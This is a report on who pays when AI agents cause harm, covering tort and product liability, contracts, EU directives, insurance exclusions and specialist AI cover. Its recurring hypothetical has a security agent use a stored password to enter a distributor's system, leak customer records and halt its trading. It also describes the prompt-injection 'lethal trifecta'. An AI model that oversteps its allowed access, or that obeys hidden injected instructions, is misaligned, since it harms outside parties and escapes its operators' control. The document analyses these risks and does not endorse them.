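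American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character AI. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman is suing the company behind an AI chatbot, but not the users who she says had it turn photographs of her into sexual images. She alleges defective design and manufacture, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance (Stone, 2026, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*). Her case is closer to the problem of agents than most chatbot suits, because she is an outsider complaining of harm from other people's use of the system.

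Product liability is a poor fit for the intrusions of 2026 because it applies to sellers, and several of the agents were running in their developers' own tests. A company that has not yet sold a model can argue that it has not supplied a product.

American and English courts also impose strict liability for a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, so the victim need not prove a defect or carelessness. American judges ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it poses a high risk of serious physical harm even when everyone takes care. Testing a frontier model for its ability to hack might qualify one day. Using an AI agent to compare prices almost certainly would not, since millions of people do similar things. Some scholars want courts or legislatures to extend strict liability to advanced AI, but a claimant today could not count on a court doing so.

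Anti-hacking law offers limited help to people harmed by AI agents. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of unauthorised access sue if they lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion. An organisation whose analysts spent a week checking what an agent had read could meet that threshold. But the act requires intentional access, and it isn't clear whose intention counts when nobody told the agent to break in. The act also expressly rules out suits for negligent software design.

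### Developer, tester, deployer and user

Several companies may have shaped what an agent did. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing responsibility through five kinds of human choice: the objective, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions, and the care taken afterwards. He thinks a developer can be responsible for known kinds of failure even if it could not predict every output, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. His scheme is a way to apply existing law, and no court has to adopt it.

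The case against a developer is clearest when the accident happens in its own testing, because no customer is involved. Legal experts told The New York Times that a developer could be liable whether it ran the test itself or used an outside firm. A company is not ordinarily liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but it can be liable for choosing or instructing the contractor badly, or for handing over work it knew to be dangerous.

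After a model's release, the deployer usually bears more responsibility because it decides which accounts the agent can open and whether a person approves its actions. A user is responsible for telling an agent to break into a system, but has probably not been careless if they asked for a list of prices.

The division of blame matters most when a defendant cannot pay. Suppose an agent does $50 million of damage during a test, and a jury puts 60 per cent of the blame on the developer, 30 per cent on the testing contractor and 10 per cent on the victim's poor security. The two defendants together owe $45 million. If the contractor is bankrupt and uninsured, the victim can still collect all $45 million from the developer in states that apply joint and several liability, but only $30 million in states that hold each defendant to its own share.

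### What contracts change

Contracts can shift these costs, for example by capping one party's liability. When CrowdStrike's faulty update grounded Delta's flights, Delta put its loss at about $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers said their contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass anyway. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has warned that the limits in its terms may not be "enforceable or adequate" after a serious incident.

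Another method is an indemnity, a promise to pay someone else's legal costs and damages. Consumer terms often require the user to indemnify the developer. Users of Claude.ai, for example, agree to indemnify Anthropic in certain kinds of dispute, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms. An indemnity is worth only what the person giving it can pay, and a subscriber could pay very little of a $100 million claim.

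Large business customers can instead bargain for the developer to indemnify them. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, discloses uncapped indemnities, which set no maximum on what the company may have to pay. AI developers' best-known indemnities cover copyright claims, not damage by agents, but copyright claims alone can be expensive. Sellers adds that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

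If a developer's indemnity were broad enough to cover an agent's actions, the developer would be responsible for claims against many customers. This would protect each customer better, but the developer and any insurer covering its contractual promises could face all the claims at once.

These contracts between the developer and the deployer do not bind outsiders such as the supplier, which can still sue either or both.

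### The American turn to liability

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration began to present liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new regulation (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. On 9 October his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm".

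The idea has support well beyond the administration. The Indian Express names as supporters Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. The FTC is investigating possible harm to consumers, and Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group.

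Eastland reports that few precedents settle who owes damages when an agent goes rogue or how careful a developer must be, and that experts doubt whether existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. If liability takes the place of rules, a court has to work out the standard of care after the damage has happened. In September 2025 senators introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers in federal court and make deployers liable for misuse.

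Much of the government action would also do little for victims or their claims on insurance. A prosecution can end in a criminal fine, which insurers generally do not pay, and an injunction can stop a company from training a model, but neither compensates victims.

Developers facing suits over chatbots have also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. The law might cover AI because a model works from its users' prompts and from text that other people wrote. But the model also composes new output, which arguably makes the information at least partly the developer's own. The Indian Express describes the question as still open in one current case. The companies have also claimed constitutional free speech protection, but the Florida judge in the Character AI case declined to apply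 it to the chatbot's output at that early stage.

Section 230 would be an awkward defence for the developer of an agent that breaks into a server, because the victim would be complaining about the intrusion and the damage, not about anything the developer published. Courts may still have to consider the defence when an agent does harm by posting or sending messages.

### Europe's two directives

The European Union has made product liability claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the EU market or into service after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

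The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update or by a failure to provide security updates, and its liability is not reduced if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Member states can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries, which the 1985 directive allowed them to do.

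Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. Neither Hugging Face nor the supplier with the broken ordering system could have claimed under it. A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed it. A developer whose model did something entirely new would try to use this defence.

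In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for the claims that this leaves out. It would have helped both companies and individuals sue for negligence under national law. They would have gained access to evidence about high-risk systems, and courts could have presumed, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A European business harmed by an agent therefore still depends on ordinary national law, whose rules on fault and economic loss differ by country.

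### When the damages exceed the company

A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can lose at most $100 billion, because its shareholders do not have to pay the rest. Such a company is judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists this cap on losses as one of the things that distort a firm's incentive to take care. Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurance start-up.

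The threat of damages stops growing once the damages exceed what a company has. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets could spend $3 billion on a safeguard that would lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Society's expected loss would fall by 1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. The company's own expected loss would fall by only 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. If liability were its only motive, it would save the $3 billion and accept the risk. Real companies have other motives, including protecting their reputation, keeping their managers out of prison and staying in business.

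Anthropic had about $132 billion at the end of June 2026, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the prospectus quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is far more than most companies could find. It would pay for a disaster on the scale of NotPetya many times over, but would cover only about 13 per cent of a $1 trillion loss. The company has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. In a bankruptcy, its suppliers could claim alongside the victims, and secured lenders would come ahead of both.

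Anthropic could have a stock market value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to press reports cited in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Victims couldn't rely on that value for compensation, because most of it reflects expected future profits and the share price would probably collapse after a disaster, just when the company needed to sell shares to pay damages. A loss of a few million dollars could leave a testing contractor or a small deployer unable to pay court-ordered damages.

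### Harm that never becomes an insured claim

The largest losses in a catastrophe may be the hardest to recover in court. Lloyd's $243 billion blackout scenario includes sales lost by businesses whose property was not damaged, and in a state that followed the Aliso Canyon decision, most of those businesses could not sue for negligence. Many American states also prevent governments from recovering the ordinary cost of police, fire crews and other emergency services from the company that caused the emergency, unless a statute allows it.

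After some disasters, victims would have no one they could usefully sue. The agent might run on stolen accounts with no traceable owner, or a foreign government might have deployed it and claim immunity. Even when a court orders a solvent developer to pay, the law can bar its insurer from covering part of the award. California, for example, does not let insurers pay punitive damages, which made up most of the Florida verdict against Tesla.

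A legislature can also limit liability after the harm has occurred. Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States enacted a law that limited the airlines' liability to the insurance they already held. The same law set up a public fund to compensate the injured and the families of the dead, most of whom had to give up the right to sue the airlines in return. Congress might do something similar for an AI developer it considered essential to the country, and taxpayers would then bear losses that victims could otherwise have claimed from the company.

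## Would ordinary business policies pay for damage by an AI agent?

If a company owes damages for something its AI agent did, an insurer will pay only if one of the company's policies covers that kind of claim. Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI, but few policies seem to contain one yet. In July 2026 Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that there was no leading case on how courts would read these exclusions. For now, older policy wording matters more, and courts have disagreed for over twenty years about how it applies to computers.

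Suppose a manufacturer gives an AI agent access to its network and tells it to find and fix security weaknesses. The agent finds a stored password for a distributor's ordering system, logs in, and continues making fixes there. It copies customer records to a public web page and changes settings, which stops the distributor from trading for six days. The distributor loses $9 million of profit, spends $2 million investigating the incident and restoring its data, and pays $4 million to the customers whose records were exposed. It sues the manufacturer for all $15 million. Assume that the manufacturer is liable for the whole sum, though the lost profit would be hard to recover in many courts.

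### General liability

The standard American general liability form covers "property damage", which means physical injury to tangible property or the loss of use of tangible property that is not injured. Since 2001 the form has stated that electronic data is not tangible property. An exclusion added in 2004 also removes coverage for damages arising from losing data, corrupting it or being unable to access it. The manufacturer's insurer would almost certainly refuse to pay the $2 million.

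Whether the policy covers the lost profit is less clear, because the distributor's computers are tangible and it could not use them for six days. In *Eyeblaster* (2010), a federal appeals court required an insurer to defend an online advertising company against a man who said the company's software had frozen his computer. The court treated the computer as tangible property that he could no longer use. The manufacturer could cite that case, but its insurer would probably win by arguing that the distributor's computers stood idle only because of what had happened to the data on them, and that the 2004 exclusion applies to such losses.

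The outcome would be different if the agent had switched off a cooling system and started a fire in the distributor's warehouse. A burnt warehouse is property damage under any reading of the policy, and the insurer would ordinarily have to pay the cost of the building and the income lost because of the fire.

The exposed records fall under another part of the form, Coverage B, which insures against publishing material that violates a person's right of privacy. In 2014 a New York trial court denied Sony this coverage after criminals stole the data of its PlayStation users, because any publishing was done by the criminals, not Sony. The manufacturer could argue that it did publish the records, through its own agent. But that may not help, because many policies now include a standard endorsement, introduced in 2014, that excludes the disclosure of confidential information.

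General liability policies also exclude harm "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". The agent may have meant to log in, but the insured is the manufacturer, which wanted its own network repaired and did not intend to harm its distributor. In a comparable case about a human employee, the Supreme Court of California held in 2018 that a general liability policy could cover a building firm accused of negligently supervising an employee who had sexually abused a child. The abuse was deliberate, but it could still be an accident from the firm's standpoint.

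An insurer would have a better argument for denying coverage if managers had left the agent running after it tried to enter other companies' systems the month before. Even then, most courts require more than proof that harm was foreseeable. Negligence already requires foreseeable harm, so excluding all foreseeable harm would leave liability insurance with very little to cover.

This policy may pay for the manufacturer's legal defense, which is expensive in a $15 million dispute, even if the insurer never pays the distributor. In most states, a general liability insurer must defend the whole lawsuit if any allegation in it could be covered.

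### Cyber cover

Cyber insurance looks like the best fit for a claim over damage by an AI agent. Fenwick calls it currently the most stable source of cover for AI risks. The insurer QBE told Reuters that its cyber policies still cover the losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

Most cyber policies pay only if there is a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, and a company's liability cover usually depends on a failure of its own security. The manufacturer deliberately gave the agent its access, so nobody broke into its network. The break-in happened at the distributor, whose computers may fall outside the manufacturer's policy. Karthik Ramakrishnan, head of the AI insurance firm Armilla AI, told Reuters that the hard cases are those with "no conventional attacker" and possibly no unauthorised use of credentials.

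The manufacturer could point out that the agent did use a password without permission, although the missing permission was the distributor's. Some cyber policies also cover claims that the policyholder's computers attacked someone else's. Insurers wrote those clauses for computers hijacked by criminals, but the wording may also cover an agent. The insurer might then cite an exclusion for deliberate or unlawful acts by the insured. Such exclusions often don't apply to a company whose rogue employee acted alone, but that exception may not extend to an agent, because an agent is not an employee.

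The manufacturer would have a stronger claim if a criminal had tricked its agent. Leung and colleagues describe a weakness that security researchers call the lethal trifecta, which arises when an agent can see private data, reads untrusted material and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document, and the agent may follow them and send the data out. Because an outside attacker would be involved, the claim would look much more like the hacking that cyber policies are designed to cover.

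The distributor's own cyber policy is the most likely to pay, because an outsider entered the distributor's system without permission, which is what the policy is meant to cover. The insurer could dispute whether an agent is an unauthorised "person" if the policy uses that term, but judges generally interpret an ambiguous policy against the insurer that drafted it. The distributor would probably collect for restoring its data and for its lost profit, after a waiting period of some hours and up to the policy's limit. The insurer could then sue the manufacturer to recover the money. That would reopen the dispute over the manufacturer's policies, with a claimant better funded than the distributor.

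### Professional and directors' cover

The manufacturer's professional liability insurer would refuse to pay, because the manufacturer was looking after its own network and provided no service to the distributor. If a security firm had run the agent for a client, the firm's professional liability policy would be the obvious one to claim on, though the insurer might still contest a suit by anyone other than the client.

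Directors' and officers' insurance would not ordinarily pay for the distributor's stoppage either. For a listed company, cover for the company itself is usually limited to claims over its shares. The policy might pay if shareholders sued the directors for letting an AI agent run unsupervised.

Insurers now ask applicants for test results and rules on human approval of AI actions. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, discusses how such statements can become warranties that an insurer uses to deny a claim. If the manufacturer had written that a person approves every action its agents take outside its network, the insurer would have a reason to refuse. According to Hindustan Times, the venture capitalist David Sacks has suggested that an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover directors because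 of a safety problem that staff had reported internally.

The date of the claim also matters. General liability policies usually apply if the accident happened during the policy period. Directors' and professional policies usually apply if the claim arrives during that period, as Halbreich explains. Suppose the agent does its damage in November, the manufacturer renews all its policies in January with new AI exclusions, and the distributor sues in March. The old general liability policy still applies, without the exclusion. The professional and directors' insurers can rely on the new exclusions, unless the manufacturer told them about the incident before the old policies ended.

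| Policy | Lost profit, $9 million | Investigation and data, $2 million | Exposed records, $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's general liability | Probably refused | Refused | Disputed, often excluded |
| Manufacturer's cyber | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Manufacturer's professional liability | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Manufacturer's directors' and officers' | Refused | Refused | Refused |
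| Distributor's own cyber | Probably paid, up to the limit | Probably paid | Probably paid in part |

Some people in the trade are more optimistic. In Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026), Ryan Griffin, who arranges cyber insurance, argues that existing policies already cover most AI-related losses. Jones Day's *A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) likewise matches familiar AI claims to familiar policies, such as a crash by a self-driving car to general liability. They are probably right about those claims, since AI is only a new way of causing a familiar kind of injury. But Griffin treats autonomous agents that do things they weren't supposed to as the frontier, where there are few precedents.

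### How courts read old wording

Lawsuits over NotPetya, a 2017 computer worm, provide the best evidence of how judges apply old clauses to new kinds of loss. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered the loss of data. Several insurers refused to pay because Western governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack, and the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

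A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in a decision that became public in January 2022. He noted that cyber attacks had been common for years, yet the insurers had never changed the clause to mention them, so Merck could reasonably think that it meant traditional warfare. An appeals court agreed in 2023, holding that the exclusion did not extend to an attack spread through a civilian company's accounting software, whoever had ordered it. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear their appeal. The food company Mondelez had sued Zurich for more than $100 million over a similar refusal, and they settled during the trial in 2022.

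Merck's victory would help the manufacturer only partly. An insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly, but the policyholder first has to prove that the policy covers the loss. Merck could do that easily because its policies expressly insured data. The manufacturer's general liability policy states that electronic data is not tangible property, and no rule about ambiguity can change that. The case is more useful for disputed questions, such as whether an exclusion for deliberate acts applies to an agent that nobody told to break in. Some courts are also less willing to favor large companies that negotiated their own wording.

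Griffin recalls that property insurers began to file cyber exclusions after the NotPetya claims. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, starting in March 2023. Merck collected because its insurers had not yet rewritten the clause, and firms with silent AI cover are in a similar position until they renew.

### The new exclusions

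Most American insurers use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 it has offered them three optional exclusions for generative AI:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy if they arise out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
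- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

All three depend on what counts as generative AI. According to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, the definition in CG 40 47 covers systems that learn from data and can create "content or responses", including code. An agent built on a language model can do that, and it probably wrote the commands that stopped the distributor's orders. The manufacturer would argue that the harm arose from an action rather than content. But the phrase "arising out of" is broad. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* contrasts it with exclusions that apply only to claims "for" a particular loss, and warns that it may exclude losses with only an incidental connection to AI.

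A Verisk spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, in a report reprinted by Hindustan Times, that the company is weighing more optional exclusions, including one for agentic AI. Lawyers for policyholders might argue that the existing exclusions therefore don't apply to agents, since a new one would otherwise be unnecessary. Insurers could answer that they only want to remove doubt. Verisk deliberately limited the existing exclusions to generative AI. Joseph Lam, who helped write them, said that AI had been in use for decades but that several customers saw unique risks in generative AI (The Insurer's *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers exclusions* (2025)).

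CG 40 47 would have a limited effect on the manufacturer's original claim. Its general liability insurer was already likely to refuse most of the $15 million because the losses concern data. The form would matter far more in the warehouse fire version, because the old wording clearly covered that damage. CG 40 48 would leave the fire covered, and CG 35 08 would not apply because the manufacturer was not selling the agent.

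The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone much further, with what it calls an absolute exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary policies. (Fiduciary cover protects the people who run staff benefit plans.) It applies to claims arising from the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", as quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Read literally, it would bar a claim because a criminal or a supplier had used AI. Insurance Journal reports that the exclusion also applies to failures in the policyholder's own AI procedures. If the manufacturer's policy had this clause, its board would have no insurance for the shareholder suit. Griffin's statement that professional and directors' policies "have no AI exclusions" was therefore too sweeping when he made it.

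Other insurers have written narrower clauses. National Law Review describes a Philadelphia Insurance clause that excludes coverage for content created with generative AI for a third party as part of a service. That exclusion would not apply to the manufacturer, which created no content for a third party. Policyholder Pulse reports that Hamilton, another insurer, excludes professional claims "in any way involving" generative AI, and that its definition names ChatGPT, Midjourney and Bard (a name Google dropped in 2024) as examples.

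Such definitions can be wide enough to cause trouble for insurers. One counts any machine-based system that turns data into predictions, content or decisions, which would include tools that businesses have used for years (ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*). National Law Review points out that policyholders can argue that a definition wide enough to cover predictive text is ambiguous, and they usually benefit if they can show this.

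Reuters found that cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions. But some are discussing an exclusion for systemic events, in which one model or platform causes losses at many organisations at once. This exclusion would not affect the manufacturer if only its own agent had gone wrong, but the manufacturer could lose its cover for the same conduct if a fault in the model also sent agents into other companies' networks across the country that week. Reuters also reports talk of excluding liability where an agent acts as designed and makes a costly decision, on the ground that this is not a cyber event.

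A less visible method is the sublimit, a lower cap on one kind of loss inside a policy with a higher overall limit. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* lists sublimits among the ways insurers are moving AI risk out of the main cover. If the manufacturer had a $20 million cyber policy with a $1 million sublimit for AI, the first page would show more than enough cover for the distributor's claim, but the insurer would pay only one-fifteenth of it.

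### Filed, in force and in use

American insurers usually have to file new wording with state regulators, so there are figures for how fast the exclusions are spreading. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to building contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that 2,369 of these were already in force. Bloomberg Law instead gives 2,369 as the number of exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies. Rosanes' account is more detailed and probably more accurate.

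Both figures count filing records, not policies or insurers, so a company that files one form in 40 states can create 40 records. "In force" means that the insurer may now attach the exclusion to policies in that state, but it might attach it to all of them or none. When AIG asked the Illinois regulator for permission to use the exclusions, it said it had "no plans to implement" them for the moment (aicentral, in *The coverage gap*). An AIG spokesman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standardised forms automatically, which he called common practice.

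CSIS cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damage. CSIS also says that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. These figures show that regulators are generally allowing the exclusions, but not how many businesses have lost cover. In many states, insurers may use commercial policy wording once they have filed it, without waiting for a decision.

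The share of policies that contain an exclusion would settle the matter, but even Verisk does not have that figure. Lam told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited and advises policyholders to worry more about old exclusions for cyber, data and professional services. That advice fits the manufacturer's case, in which a data exclusion from 2004 was the main obstacle to coverage.

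The filings also miss part of the market. Insurers often cover unusual or very large risks on a "non-admitted" basis, which means they do not have to file their policy wording with the states. Rosanes notes that exclusions in these policies probably add to the total. A frontier developer is more likely than a building contractor to buy this kind of cover, so the public count may be least informative about the companies with the largest potential losses.

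### How much cover is silent?

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market from public documents. They listed 55 AI threats, from invented facts to rogue agents, and 26 insurance items: 14 specialist AI products and endorsements, six ordinary types of policy and six kinds of exclusion. Three people separately judged every combination of threat and item. They marked a combination affirmative if the insurer's material expressly covered the threat, excluded if the material expressly ruled it out, and silent if the answer depended on contested wording. If they still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious mark.

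Of the 1,430 combinations, 969 had no public position. Of the other 461, 243 were affirmative, 127 silent and 91 excluded. Leung and colleagues sort the threats into four tiers. Several insurers openly cover threats in the first tier, such as invented facts and copyright claims. The second tier contains threats on which policies are silent, such as staff using AI tools without permission, and the third contains threats that some insurers exclude. The fourth contains problems that ordinary private insurance handles badly, including the lethal trifecta, companies that lie about their AI, and the failure of one model that thousands of firms use. Leung and colleagues consider the failure of a shared model the only truly new difficulty for insurers.

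The affirmative share of 53 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds, because it largely reflects what went into the table. More than half of the items are specialist AI products, and each counts as much as the standard cyber policy that businesses everywhere buy. The coders also had to mark a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, whatever the contract might say. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this and call their affirmative count an upper bound. They marked the ISO forms as excluding only three threats, against 39 for one Berkley form, but warn that the ISO wording may exclude a good deal more in practice.

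In a companion paper, the same team compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products expressly covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, although the records contained no case of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Incident records are a poor guide to cost, but the comparison suggests that insurers are not simply designing products around the most frequent problems.

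The estimate that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is silent can also be true, because it concerns how much exposure each kind of policy carries, not how many products exist. Hindustan Times credits the estimate to Aon and PYMNTS credits it to AIUC's report, but neither article explains how it was calculated. If it is roughly right, the specialist products are a small addition to a large amount of cover that insurers have never priced. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Baiju Devani of Armilla, which sells such products, described a growing gap between what insurers intend to cover and what they do cover.

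*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the think tank RAND, compared AI incidents, American lawsuits and state laws with the wording that insurers had filed. It too found a fragmented market that lagged behind the spread of AI in business. The incidents mainly involved misinformation, and the lawsuits mainly concerned intellectual property. Neither is much like an agent shutting down a distributor, so the records available to insurers in 2026 are mostly about other problems. RAND also identified five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across several types of insurance at once.

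### Marsh's objection

Insurers say they need exclusions because they can't yet judge the risk. CSIS stresses that insurers cannot see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for or whether its safeguards exist. Lam told Insurance Journal that if underwriters could not exclude what they don't understand, they "might just walk away from the risk", in which case the customer would lose the whole policy, not just its cover for AI.

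Marsh, the world's biggest insurance broker, opposes AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its insurance broking arm, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on an exclusion, according to the Wall Street Journal's account of the letter, reprinted in Hindustan Times. Marsh acts for insurance buyers, so it has an interest in keeping their cover broad. But it also places a great deal of business, so insurers have reason to take the threat seriously. McMullin had already predicted that market pressure would make some insurers hesitate to exclude AI, because AI is now part of nearly every customer's operations and a policy that excludes it is worth much less.

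Studer's argument is strongest for ordinary cases, such as the contractor who used AI for one estimate and could lose cover for a later accident on the same job. He was more careful about agents. He accepted in his letter that brokers, insurers and clients would have to work together on "genuinely novel exposures" from agentic AI and autonomous decisions. The manufacturer's claim involves one of these exposures, so even the insurers' most powerful critic has not asked them to cover it on the old terms.

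## How much AI cover can be bought, and how much do leading developers hold?

Companies worried about silent cover or the new exclusions can buy policies that expressly cover AI, with reported limits from about $2 million to $50 million. Most of these policies suit deployers whose AI tools make predictable kinds of mistakes. The developers of the most capable models could owe far more than these limits. Little is public about their insurance, but the available evidence suggests they would pay for a very large loss mostly out of their own money.

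### Insuring an error rate

The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold AI insurance since 2018 under the name aiSure. The basic product backs an AI vendor's promise to customers about how well its software will work. Munich Re's specialists first examine the model and its test results to estimate how often it will fall short. The insurance pays if performance drops below the promised level.

Suppose a vendor promises that its software will misread no more than 2 per cent of a customer's invoices, and agrees to pay $20 for every mistake beyond that. The customer runs a million invoices through the software, which misreads 3.5 per cent of them. That is 15,000 more mistakes than promised, so the vendor owes $300,000 and the insurer reimburses it. If the software misread every invoice, the vendor would owe $19.6 million. The insurer knows this worst case before it signs, and can roughly estimate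 from the test results how likely smaller shortfalls are.

This design doesn't suit an agent that breaks into another company's network. In the earlier example, a manufacturer told its agent to fix security weaknesses, and the agent carried on into a distributor's ordering system and caused $15 million of losses there. A performance guarantee for that agent might measure the share of weaknesses it found and fixed, and the agent could have scored well on that measure despite the losses it caused.

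Armilla, a Canadian firm that sells AI liability cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, also tests a customer's system before insuring it. Its policy can pay legal claims from outsiders as well as the customer's own losses, but the trigger is still underperformance. For example, it might pay if a chatbot that answered correctly 95 per cent of the time in Armilla's assessment later managed only 85 per cent. It would be harder to claim if the chatbot's accuracy had stayed at 95 per cent and one of its wrong answers did serious harm. Armilla has advertised limits of up to $25 million.

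### Insuring harm to other people

Testudo's cover is based on harm rather than the error rate. S&P Global describes the product as protection for entities when their generative AI system "causes harm", and reports that Testudo's chief executive, Lewin-Smith, regards lawsuits over injuries as a major category of AI claims. He also thinks many insurers don't realise that they could be exposed to such suits. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the previous section's evidence on silent cover supports it. Testudo's focus on generative AI leaves it unclear whether the product covers the actions of agents. A policyholder would argue that those actions count as generative AI and the insurer might argue that they don't, which reverses their positions in the dispute over the new exclusions.

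The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose $100 billion disaster scenario appeared earlier, comes closest to insuring damage caused by autonomous AI, because it designed its cover for AI agents. To buy the insurance, a company must meet a standard called AIUC-1. Auditors check its controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data or take harmful actions. AIUC's reported limit of $50 million is at the top of the range, and would cover the manufacturer's $15 million claim if the manufacturer had bought the policy and the claim met its terms. The obvious customers, though, are companies selling agents for a defined job, such as answering customers' calls. An auditor can test an agent like that fairly thoroughly, but testing a frontier model for everything its users might ask it to do takes much more work.

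Cowbell, an American insurer, became known for selling cyber cover to small and mid-sized businesses. For a firm of that size with one customer service chatbot, $2 million of cover may be plenty, but it would pay about 13 per cent of the distributor's losses.

### What affirmative policies leave out

Affirmative cover also has gaps. Bloomberg Law reports that some AI products cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. The manufacturer would have declared that its agent was for repairing its own network, so the insurer could refuse to pay because the agent was working on someone else's. AI companies also replace their models every few months, and a policy that lists one model by name may not apply to its successor. Bloomberg Law advises buyers to check whether a policy covers the more autonomous systems they could be using by the time it expires.

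Other products exclude "black-box" systems, which the policyholder can't explain. A strict reading of that exclusion could remove most of the cover that a company using a large language model wants. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior" of their models, and a company that deploys a model knows less about it than the developer does. An insurer that sold such a policy to a user of language models, knowing that the models were black boxes, might struggle to enforce the exclusion in court, but the policyholder would have to litigate to find out.

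Even the definition of AI varies between forms. One covers a system that uses "human-defined objectives" to make predictions or decisions, while another refers to systems with "varying levels of autonomy". The first could lead to a dispute over whether it covers an agent that set itself a goal along the way, such as getting into the distributor's system, because no human defined that objective.

These limits are per policy, so a company that wanted more cover could try to stack several policies into a tower. Six policies of $50 million each would total $300 million, the highest figure reported for OpenAI, if six insurers were willing to sell them and didn't all rely on the same reinsurers.

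### OpenAI's $300 million

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in insurance for emerging AI risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* attributes the figure to people familiar with the matter. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) adds that the report contained conflicting figures, and that $300 million was the most that might be insured.

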